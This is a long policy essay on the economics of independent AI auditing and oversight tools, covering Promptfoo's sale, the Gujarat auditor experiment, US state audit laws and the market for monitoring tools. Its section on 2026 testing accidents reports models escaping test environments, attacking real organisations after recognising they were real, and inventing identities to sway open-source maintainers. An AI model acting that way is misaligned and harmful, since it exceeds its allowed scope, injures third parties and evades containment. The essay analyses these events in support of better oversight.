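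### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

An AI developer can also buy the company that makes the tests. Promptfoo, founded in 2024, makes free software that attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying the company to build the tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reports an earlier valuation of $119 million.

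The founders promised that Promptfoo would remain open source and keep supporting models from many companies. By June, OpenAI (2026) was winding down its own testing product, Evals, and recommending Promptfoo to its users.

Open code limits the damage to independence, because anyone can read Promptfoo's tests, run them locally or start a separate version. But testing software needs new attacks as developers fix old weaknesses, and the 23-person team that wrote Promptfoo was joining OpenAI, whose models Promptfoo tests. Those promises don't require OpenAI to look first for attacks that expose weaknesses in its own models. Anthropic, by contrast, gave its tool Petri to a non-profit.

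The sale may also influence testers that remain independent. If a start-up is worth $119 million to a developer, and harsh findings would cut the chance of a sale by ten percentage points, publishing them would cost the owners about $12 million in expected value. A security company would have less of a conflict of interest as a buyer because it does not usually train frontier models, although it may want developers as customers.

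### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

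Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
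- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. The study's estimates imply these shares of readings within the legal limits:

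| | Auditors' reports | Colleges' re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old system, false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For airborne dust, auditors reported that 73 percent of factories were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the colleges found 19 percent in that range. Under the new system, the auditors' figure fell to 39 percent, still above the colleges' 14 percent.

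Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year). These firms reported higher pollution under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms.

Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations in factories under the new system, according to a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

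Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The higher fee may also have mattered, because it covered the cost of doing the work.

### What would carry over to a few AI developers

A central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest possible sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but they recommend more research before anyone chooses. A voluntary pool would be fragile in such a small industry. If five developers paid equal shares and one left, the budget would fall by 20 percent, whereas losing one of 473 factories would cut it by about 0.2 percent. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing their share.

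Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient assessor, but only if they had to admit whoever was assigned. Gujarat's regulator told factories they had to use the assigned auditor. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator took part in the study from the start. Frontier developers mostly choose which assessors to admit, so they could turn one away or give it less information than they would give a team they trusted.

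Re-checking would have to be more frequent for AI assessors than for factory auditors in Gujarat. An audit team there could visit 15 factories three times a year. If each of those 45 visits had an independent 20 percent chance of a re-check, the chance that none would be re-checked is $0.8^{45}$, or about 0.004 percent. For an AI assessor that made five assessments a year, the chance would be $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent. A regulator could re-check all five, but it would need a second qualified team with the same access.

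Some AI findings would also be hard to re-check. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether a model is hiding its aims, with no known answer to check them against, whereas two laboratories can measure the dust from the same chimney. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the person paying for the inspection changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could have a developer train a hidden fault into some test models and see which assessors find it. This would test competence as well as honesty, but only on faults that someone had thought to plant.

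The experiment is less informative about embedded evaluators. Some psychologists argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's affairs. The Gujarat results show that better incentives can still make auditors more honest, but those auditors spent only about a day at each factory, three times a year. METR's team at Anthropic will become much more familiar with the people whose work it judges.

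Accurate reports may also lead to less change in the AI industry. Gujarat's factories reduced their pollution under a regulator that was willing to cut off their electricity, but a frontier developer that receives a critical report can often decide for itself how to respond.

### The testing accidents of 2026

An assessor that is independent of a developer is not necessarily competent. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had got onto the internet and broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's tests already had an open route out, whereas in the separate attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of OpenAI's own test environment.

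Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail. Anthropic's models were supposed to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that there was no internet access, but the test machines had it. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Some models reached real organisations and attacked them as if they were part of the exercise.

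Both companies had made mistakes. Irregular had given one fictional target a name that matched a real website. Anthropic had not told its models where they could look. Neither company had tested every connection before starting or watched the logs as the tests ran. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

The models' behaviour was also at fault. Claude Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system and carried on, whereas a newer research model stopped when it realised the same thing. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but that explanation also makes its product look better. The company has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review.

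The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Reading a small random sample would almost certainly have missed them. The chance of including at least one of the six in a sample that covers a fraction $f$ of the runs is approximately

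$$1-(1-f)^6.$$

With a sample of 1,000 runs, the chance is about 4 percent. For a 95 percent chance, Anthropic would have had to read about 39 percent of the runs, or some 55,000. It would have been far easier to check, before the first run, whether the machines could reach the internet. A security researcher quoted by Semafor called such precautions "basic control measures".

Because three developers used the same contractor, Irregular, weaknesses in its test environments affected all three, much as Takata's defective inflators affected 19 carmakers. Irregular was well funded. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular's 2025 funding round, led by the investment firms Sequoia and Redpoint, valued the company at $450 million.

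Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it first saw signs of the problem. It has promised to monitor test records continuously, check its contractors more rigorously and secure test environments as carefully as any other system that runs its models. Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests and, according to Semafor, does not plan to restore it until it can contain them better. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Irregular also called for closer cooperation across the industry. Testing without internet access is safer but less realistic, because a real attacker would have a connection.

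Like developers and contractors, UK AISI had trouble. It reported that models had behaved in ways its tests did not allow. ComplexDiscovery reports that in the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the real maintainers of open-source software. AISI said that the attempts failed, that it found no real-world harm, and that no model had escaped from its test environment.

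### How much a short test can establish

An assessor can contain a model safely and still misjudge what it can do. Brundage and colleagues write that assessors rarely have more than a few weeks to test a model and often have only days, while aircraft certification takes months. Some developers also switch to weaker versions of a model when their servers are overloaded, without telling the assessor, which can make the model seem less dangerous than it is.

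Few attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model fails a dangerous task in all $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence is the $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad p=\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be 1 percent. If users tried the same thing 10,000 times, they might succeed about 100 times. This calculation does not account for better ways of prompting the model, which might succeed much more often than any the assessor tried.

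The test may also measure the wrong ability. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, a hacking exercise may show that a model is good at puzzles without showing that it could attack a real network.

Governments could do more of the testing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were greater and a few companies dominated the market. The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and that private auditors handle much of the rest under public supervision. It suggests that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. But the comparison shows only what governments usually do, because it did not measure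 which systems worked best.

Brundage and colleagues prefer mainly private auditing under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the technology. Their own figures weaken that argument, since they put UK AISI at more than 100 technical staff and METR at 21 to 50 people. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, has far fewer resources, so the budget a government provides may matter more than whether the assessor is public or private. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI oversight. A public assessor can risk offending developers because it doesn't need their money, but it still depends on ministers, who can cut its budget or ignore its reports.

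## Laws, pledges and lobbying that create demand for AI audits

Before 2026, frontier developers in the United States worked with outside assessors only when they chose to. Illinois then passed a law that makes the largest developers hire an auditor every year. California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't make anyone hire one.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the same date for the framework requirement, so the first auditors may have only a few months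 of compliance to examine.

*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state bill, also sets out Illinois's terms for audits. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work. Its report must assess whether the developer substantially complied with the law, identify any material deviations, and evaluate the developer's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency can obtain the full report, and the developer publishes a summary.

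Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier AI. The penalties are also small for companies this large. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of that revenue. The fine might cost less than a thorough audit, although a developer would have trouble explaining to customers why it had skipped the audit.

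### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both Californian bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates the status of "independent verification organisation" for AI auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI model. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. These auditors may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result.

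The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

AB 1405 covers a different service, the "covered AI audit", which checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or carry out such an audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. The auditor must give the audited company a report that covers any deficiencies and any gaps in the auditor's access, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

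Registered auditors may not examine their own work. Gray Swan, which sells protective software and also tests models, could not carry out a covered audit of safeguards it had built for the same developer. Auditors may not assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the company in the previous 12 months. They also may not seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped them from taking one for a year afterward. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession.

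The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* explains that the bill was meant to prepare for audits that later laws might require. California has come close to requiring them several times. An early version of SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, required an annual outside audit, but the final law does not. Legislators also removed audit requirements from bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots.

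### New York, the European Union and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the laws in California and Illinois, it covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Act does not require audits, so a developer can comply without hiring an assessor.

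The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to appoint qualified outside evaluators for their most capable models. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluator. The code suggests searching through a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

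The exception for a failed search resembles the suspension clause in the 1970 Clean Air Act, since both excuse a company when what it needs is unavailable. But carmakers had to convince the EPA at a public hearing before they got a delay, whereas a developer can decide for itself that its search has failed, and regulators may review that decision only later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

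U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 that would make large AI developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would check whether a developer complied with the law and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. After Illinois passed its law, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that federal legislation was unlikely in the near term.

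The White House has instead relied on a voluntary agreement with no legal force. According to the Associated Press (September 2026), President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and by the end of November both had signed agreements with assessors. The developers chose the assessors and negotiated the terms, and no outside body can make them renew the agreements. But the pledges created paid work for assessors more than a year before the first Illinois audits.

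The table compares the laws and the EU code.

| Measure | Who must hire an assessor | What the assessor examines | Who may do the work | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework | An independent third party | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | A model's risks | Organisations designated by the state | Criteria due by January 2028 |
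| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors | Registration from January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No outside audit | Not applicable | January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed, with exceptions | Serious risks from the most capable models | Qualified independent evaluators | Published July 2025 |

### Why an audit law sells inspections rather than devices

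Under the 1975 emission standards, a carmaker whose cars exceeded the exhaust limits had to buy or build something that cleaned the exhaust. This created a possible national market for catalyst makers of about $570 million a year.

A developer can meet the Illinois audit requirement by obtaining a report, and it would have to buy the same audit whether its monitoring system was poor or excellent. Demand therefore depends on the number of large developers. If ten developers each paid $3 million a year, the market would be worth $30 million.

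Suppose a monitor catches a share $q$ of an AI agent's dangerous actions. A performance standard would set a minimum $\bar q$ and require

$$q\ge\bar q.$$

An audit of the developer's own framework checks instead whether

$$q\ge q_d,$$

where $q_d$ is the level the developer has promised. If the monitor catches 70 percent of dangerous actions and the law demands 95, the developer has to improve it or buy a better one. If the framework promises only 60 percent, or promises "regular monitoring" without giving a number, the same monitor passes. The developer can also make the audit easier by promising less, although the law does fix which subjects a framework must cover.

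Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. That is a real change, because an auditor may discover that a developer has broken its promises. But neither SB 315 nor the other measures set a minimum level of oversight performance.

California briefly considered something closer to a technology-forcing mandate. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write "advanced safety standards" for AI systems. To meet them, a system would have had to go well beyond the legal minimum and show results in practice. The standards would have been voluntary, but buyers might have demanded them. Legislators removed the commission and the standards from the bill in August.

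The bill's definition of an audit also changed. According to its history on CalMatters, the 24 August version still defined a covered audit as a test of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Two days later, the definition covered only tests of internal controls, processes and systems. An accounting firm can learn to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but finding out whether a model can help someone attack a power grid takes a specialist such as METR or Irregular.

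Anthropic made the same distinction in its letter supporting SB 813, arguing that ordinary audits assess internal controls, while the new verification organisations could assess the models themselves. Illinois therefore requires developers to buy the more routine service, but the technical one remains optional under US state law.

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a performance standard, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A regulator would block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards. Developers would then have to fix those models, which could create demand for oversight tools. But someone would first have to define a passing result, which is much harder for loss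 of control than for carbon monoxide emissions.

### Who lobbied for audits

Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, sponsored SB 813 and had an interest in the outcome. In April 2025, a state senate committee said Fathom had "hopes of becoming" one of the bill's certifying organisations. Fathom had told the committee that it was one of only a handful of bodies likely to qualify.

Fathom argued that expert verifiers could update their standards faster than a government agency could. It also expected developers to compete for verification because their customers would value it. Fathom was asking for a rule that could bring it business, as Engelhard was when it defended the emission limits, but the final law doesn't guarantee Fathom any customers.

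Some assessors lobbied as well. BABL AI, which audits hiring software, supported AB 1405 in 2025. Its founder, Shea Brown, testified for the bill, also representing an international association of algorithm auditors. Eticas, another auditing firm, supported SB 813.

The specialist frontier-model testers METR, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and Gray Swan do not appear on the list of organisations that took positions on SB 813. Fear of retaliation from their few customers for backing a rule those customers opposed is a poor explanation, because Anthropic supported the bill. The testers may have expected little work from a voluntary law, or had no staff to spare for lobbying.

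The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) campaigns for frontier AI audits but does not carry them out. Its founder, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy adviser and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that its funders included Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, the start-up that insures AI agents. No insurer took a public position on SB 813, so any influence insurers had on the bill was probably indirect.

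### Why developers supported what carmakers would have fought

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois law, and Anthropic also backed SB 813. In 1973, by contrast, every carmaker denied that catalysts could meet the full 1975 limits in time.

The difference in what the laws demand explains much of this. Emission limits forced carmakers to redesign their products and raise their prices. An audit does not require a company to change its model, and its cost is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had also worked with outside assessors for years, so a compulsory audit would require a bigger change from competitors that had done less. General Motors similarly defended the interim limits after spending heavily on converters.

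Developers that support audits may not be acting from purely commercial motives. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted to experiment with the design first. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become real enough to justify binding rules. His proposal would also let a regulator stop Anthropic from selling a model, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to get a rule that costs little to comply with. Other developers' willingness to accept such a rule would be a better test of the industry's attitude than their support for audits.

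The technology industry as a whole was less supportive. The Business Software Alliance, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce all opposed SB 813. In a 2025 letter against AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". The carmakers had similarly argued that the technology required of them was not ready.

### Legal protection for certified developers

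The first full version of SB 813 would have rewarded certified developers with a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless they had acted intentionally. The senate committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

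Such a defence could also weaken the reason to take further precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $k$ and reduces the chance of an accident by $d$, and an accident would cause damage $H$ for which the developer is liable. If certification defeats a share $s$ of valid claims, the precaution pays for itself when

$$(1-s)\,dH>k.$$

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and reduces the probability of $1 billion in damage by two percentage points. Without certification, the precaution saves the developer $20 million in expected damages, so it is worth buying. If certification defeats 60 percent of claims, the saving falls to $8 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Under the complete defence, the precaution would save the developer nothing.

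Legislators weakened the protection in stages. They first replaced the defence with a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. In the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This mostly answers the original objection. The Business Software Alliance complained that even this version might pressure companies into buying audits that are supposed to be voluntary. Assessors would welcome that pressure, because nothing else in SB 813 makes anyone hire them.

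### Verifiers that compete to be lenient

The same committee warned that verifiers competing for business would have reason to lower their standards, while Fathom predicted that competition would raise them. The outcome depends on whether the people who rely on a verdict can tell a strict verifier from a lenient one. If they can, a pass from the strict verifier is worth more, and developers may pay extra for it. Otherwise, both passes are worth the same, and developers have more reason to hire the lenient verifier.

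The false reports under Gujarat's old system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, support the committee's view. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but a verifier can still lose future fees if a harsh report drives the client away. For example, losing a client that would have paid $3 million a year for four more years costs the verifier $12 million. The Illinois law also lets the developer choose its auditor, though state officials can read the report and may notice if it is superficial.

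In June 2026 Anthropic proposed pooled or government funding for evaluators, which would reduce their dependence on any one developer. Neither California nor Illinois adopted it.

Opponents also doubted that California could write good standards. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the proposed seven-member commission could not know enough about every use of AI, from hospitals to power grids. The final law gives the work to an existing agency, which must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise, but the engineers will advise the state on how to judge auditors who may audit their employers.

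In 2025, the Business Software Alliance objected that AI auditing was too immature to be required by law. An assembly committee replied that many auditing firms already existed, largely because of a New York City law.

### What New York City's hiring law produced

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

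For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, as well as for combinations of them. The impact ratio compares each group with the one selected most often:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}.$$

If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Under this law, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The law therefore created much more demand for people who calculate ratios than for software that selects more fairly.

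It did help create an industry. The assembly committee named Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI as examples of firms in the market. BABL AI later supported AB 1405, which suggests that companies that gain business from one mandate may lobby for more regulation.

Few employers published the audits, however. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Outsiders could not tell which employers were breaking the law, so they could hardly enforce it by complaining.

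The city did little to check whether employers complied. The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in about two years, and its helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, so an employer risked little by ignoring the law.

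Illinois should find it easier to detect a missing audit, because only a few well-known developers exceed the revenue threshold and the attorney general can ask each for its report. But the state bars its cities from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If the state's auditors turn out to be lenient, Chicago will not be able to pass a stricter audit law.

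## What it would take for an independent oversight-tool industry to form

An outside company will develop an oversight tool only if it expects enough sales to cover the cost. Catalyst makers could expect such sales because the 1975 limits in practice required a converter on most new cars.

### How large each market could be

US sales of 1975-model cars and station wagons came to 8.237 million, according to EPA's *Light-Duty Automotive Technology and Fuel Economy Trends* (2007). Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price*, report that 15 percent of that year's vehicles had no catalyst. At Dexter's figure of $110 per converter, buyers therefore paid about

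$$8.237\text{ million}\times 0.85\times \$110\approx \$770\text{ million}.$$

The 85 percent figure is uncertain. According to the 2004 study, Chrysler avoided converters until 1977, but Dexter says that 75 percent of Chrysler's 1975 cars had one. If only 75 percent of all cars had converters, the total would be $680 million. Catalyst makers received about $400 million of the $770 million, based on the EPA's earlier estimate of $57 a car for the catalyst. Consumer prices have since risen roughly sixfold, so that would be about $2.4 billion a year today.

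Frontier audits have far fewer buyers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a more thorough one $1 million or more, and continuous auditing several million dollars a year. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year for continuous auditing, the market would be $50 million a year, about 2 percent of the catalyst makers' market. METR alone obtained donation commitments of more than $50 million in six months.

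A monitoring tool could earn more, because sales would grow with the use of AI. Suppose the seller charges a percentage of what developers earn from the work it monitors. The market is then

$$M=R\,a\,s\,f,$$

where $R$ is developers' revenue from model use, $a$ the share of that revenue that comes from monitored work, $s$ the share of monitoring that developers buy from outsiders, and $f$ the fee. The table assumes revenue of $100 billion a year and that a viable toolmaker needs $50 million a year.

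| Scenario | Monitored work ($a$) | Bought outside ($s$) | Fee ($f$) | Market | Viable firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers monitor everything | 100% | 50% | 1% | $500 million | 10 |
| They monitor only agents | 40% | 50% | 1% | $200 million | 4 |
| Only agents, and large developers build their own tools | 40% | 5% | 1% | $20 million | 0 |
| Only agents, and a free tool forces prices down | 40% | 50% | 0.1% | $20 million | 0 |

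Halving any of the four factors halves the market, but some are more uncertain than others. Revenue could easily be half or twice the assumed figure, while outside purchases and the fee could both fall close to zero. The third row assumes that the largest developers earn 95 percent of the revenue and make their own monitors, so only smaller developers buy them. Like these smaller developers, American Motors relied on outside suppliers. This let it avoid major research spending, but it usually had to accept the suppliers' price, as Chen and colleagues note in their study of the car industry.

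Computing costs would far exceed the fee. OpenAI's monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitors. If developers spend 40 percent of their revenue on running models, monitoring their agents at that rate would cost $3.2 billion a year in computing. A 1 percent fee would raise at most $400 million, so the seller could supply the software but the developer would have to pay to run it. A tool that did the same job with half the computing would save developers $1.6 billion a year. That would give them a reason to buy it even without a mandate, much as better fuel economy gave General Motors its own reason to want converters.

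### Giving outside tools access to developers' systems

Brundage and colleagues propose secure environments where outsiders can test a developer's model but cannot remove the weights, and where the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. For training records and other documents, they suggest monitored laptops, supervised work at the developer's offices, and "clean teams", a term from company mergers for people who may see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

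The technology is at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried OpenMined's PySyft software with secure enclaves on Nvidia chips. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides data from other users of the machine. The trials protected both sides' information but covered only small systems not in commercial use.

Cheaper access could make a sale worthwhile for both sides when it otherwise would not be. In the earlier example of automated research, a developer could build a tool for $200,000 but would have to spend $500,000 to let an outsider in, so it would refuse even a free product. If a shared secure environment cut the cost of access to $50,000, the developer could pay up to $150,000 for the tool, and the seller would need only $120,000. The main objection is that a breach could expose the weights, and that a supplier working for several developers could carry one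 company's secrets to another.

Staff also need to know what they may tell outsiders. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Brundage and colleagues recommend written agreements on access and independent mediators who can settle disputes quickly.

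Common technical interfaces would reduce the work of adapting tools to each developer's systems. If ten tools must each connect separately to five developers' systems, engineers must build and maintain 50 connections. With one shared format for records of what models do, each tool and each developer needs only one connection, for a total of 15. Text records would be fairly easy to standardise, but activations would be much harder because models differ internally and a probe trained on one will not normally work on another. Developers may also object that a fixed format would slow their engineers down or reveal how a model works.

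### What the four assurance levels would require

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They estimated the dates in January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume significant investment soon.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a system, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Now |
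| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals, samples of training records, staff interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring system or hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

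The higher levels are meant to prevent findings that are correct but misleading. An auditor may show that a developer's main public model is well controlled without ever seeing a riskier model that only staff use. The developer may relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. A developer can also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards.

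AAL-3 and AAL-4 would create demand for products as well as auditors' time. Auditors would need records that a developer cannot secretly alter, software that detects changes in a model's behaviour, and "compute accounting", which tracks how a developer's chips have been used and could reveal an undisclosed training run. Since Brundage and colleagues consider these levels not yet feasible, a law that required AAL-3 by a fixed date would be a technology-forcing mandate.

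But an assurance level measures confidence in a finding, not the safety of a model. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. A law that set only the level would therefore create a market for tools that check developers' claims, but less of a market for tools that control AI systems. A second rule would have to set how well the safeguards must work.

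California may partly meet these conditions. According to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him in November on whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit.

Someone would also have to check the auditors' work. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, which in the United States answer to a supervisory board. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who would audit the auditors under the White House accord. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from a rule favouring accredited firms.

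### Pools, public buyers and insurers

Under AAL-3, auditors' pay would have to come from someone other than the company they audit. A levy on developers could raise the money cheaply. If developers earn $100 billion a year, 0.05 percent of that would cover the $50 million that continuous auditing might cost. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model", and a levy would give them steady income. Paying for tools this way would be harder, because whoever managed the money would have to choose which products to fund, and if they chose badly, a better tool might never find a buyer.

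Governments could instead act as customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public bodies require frontier audits when they buy AI systems, with stricter requirements in health and defence. Those contracts could also require oversight tools that meet a set standard. This would raise the price the government pays, and a developer could still give up public contracts or use the tools only on the models it sells to the state.

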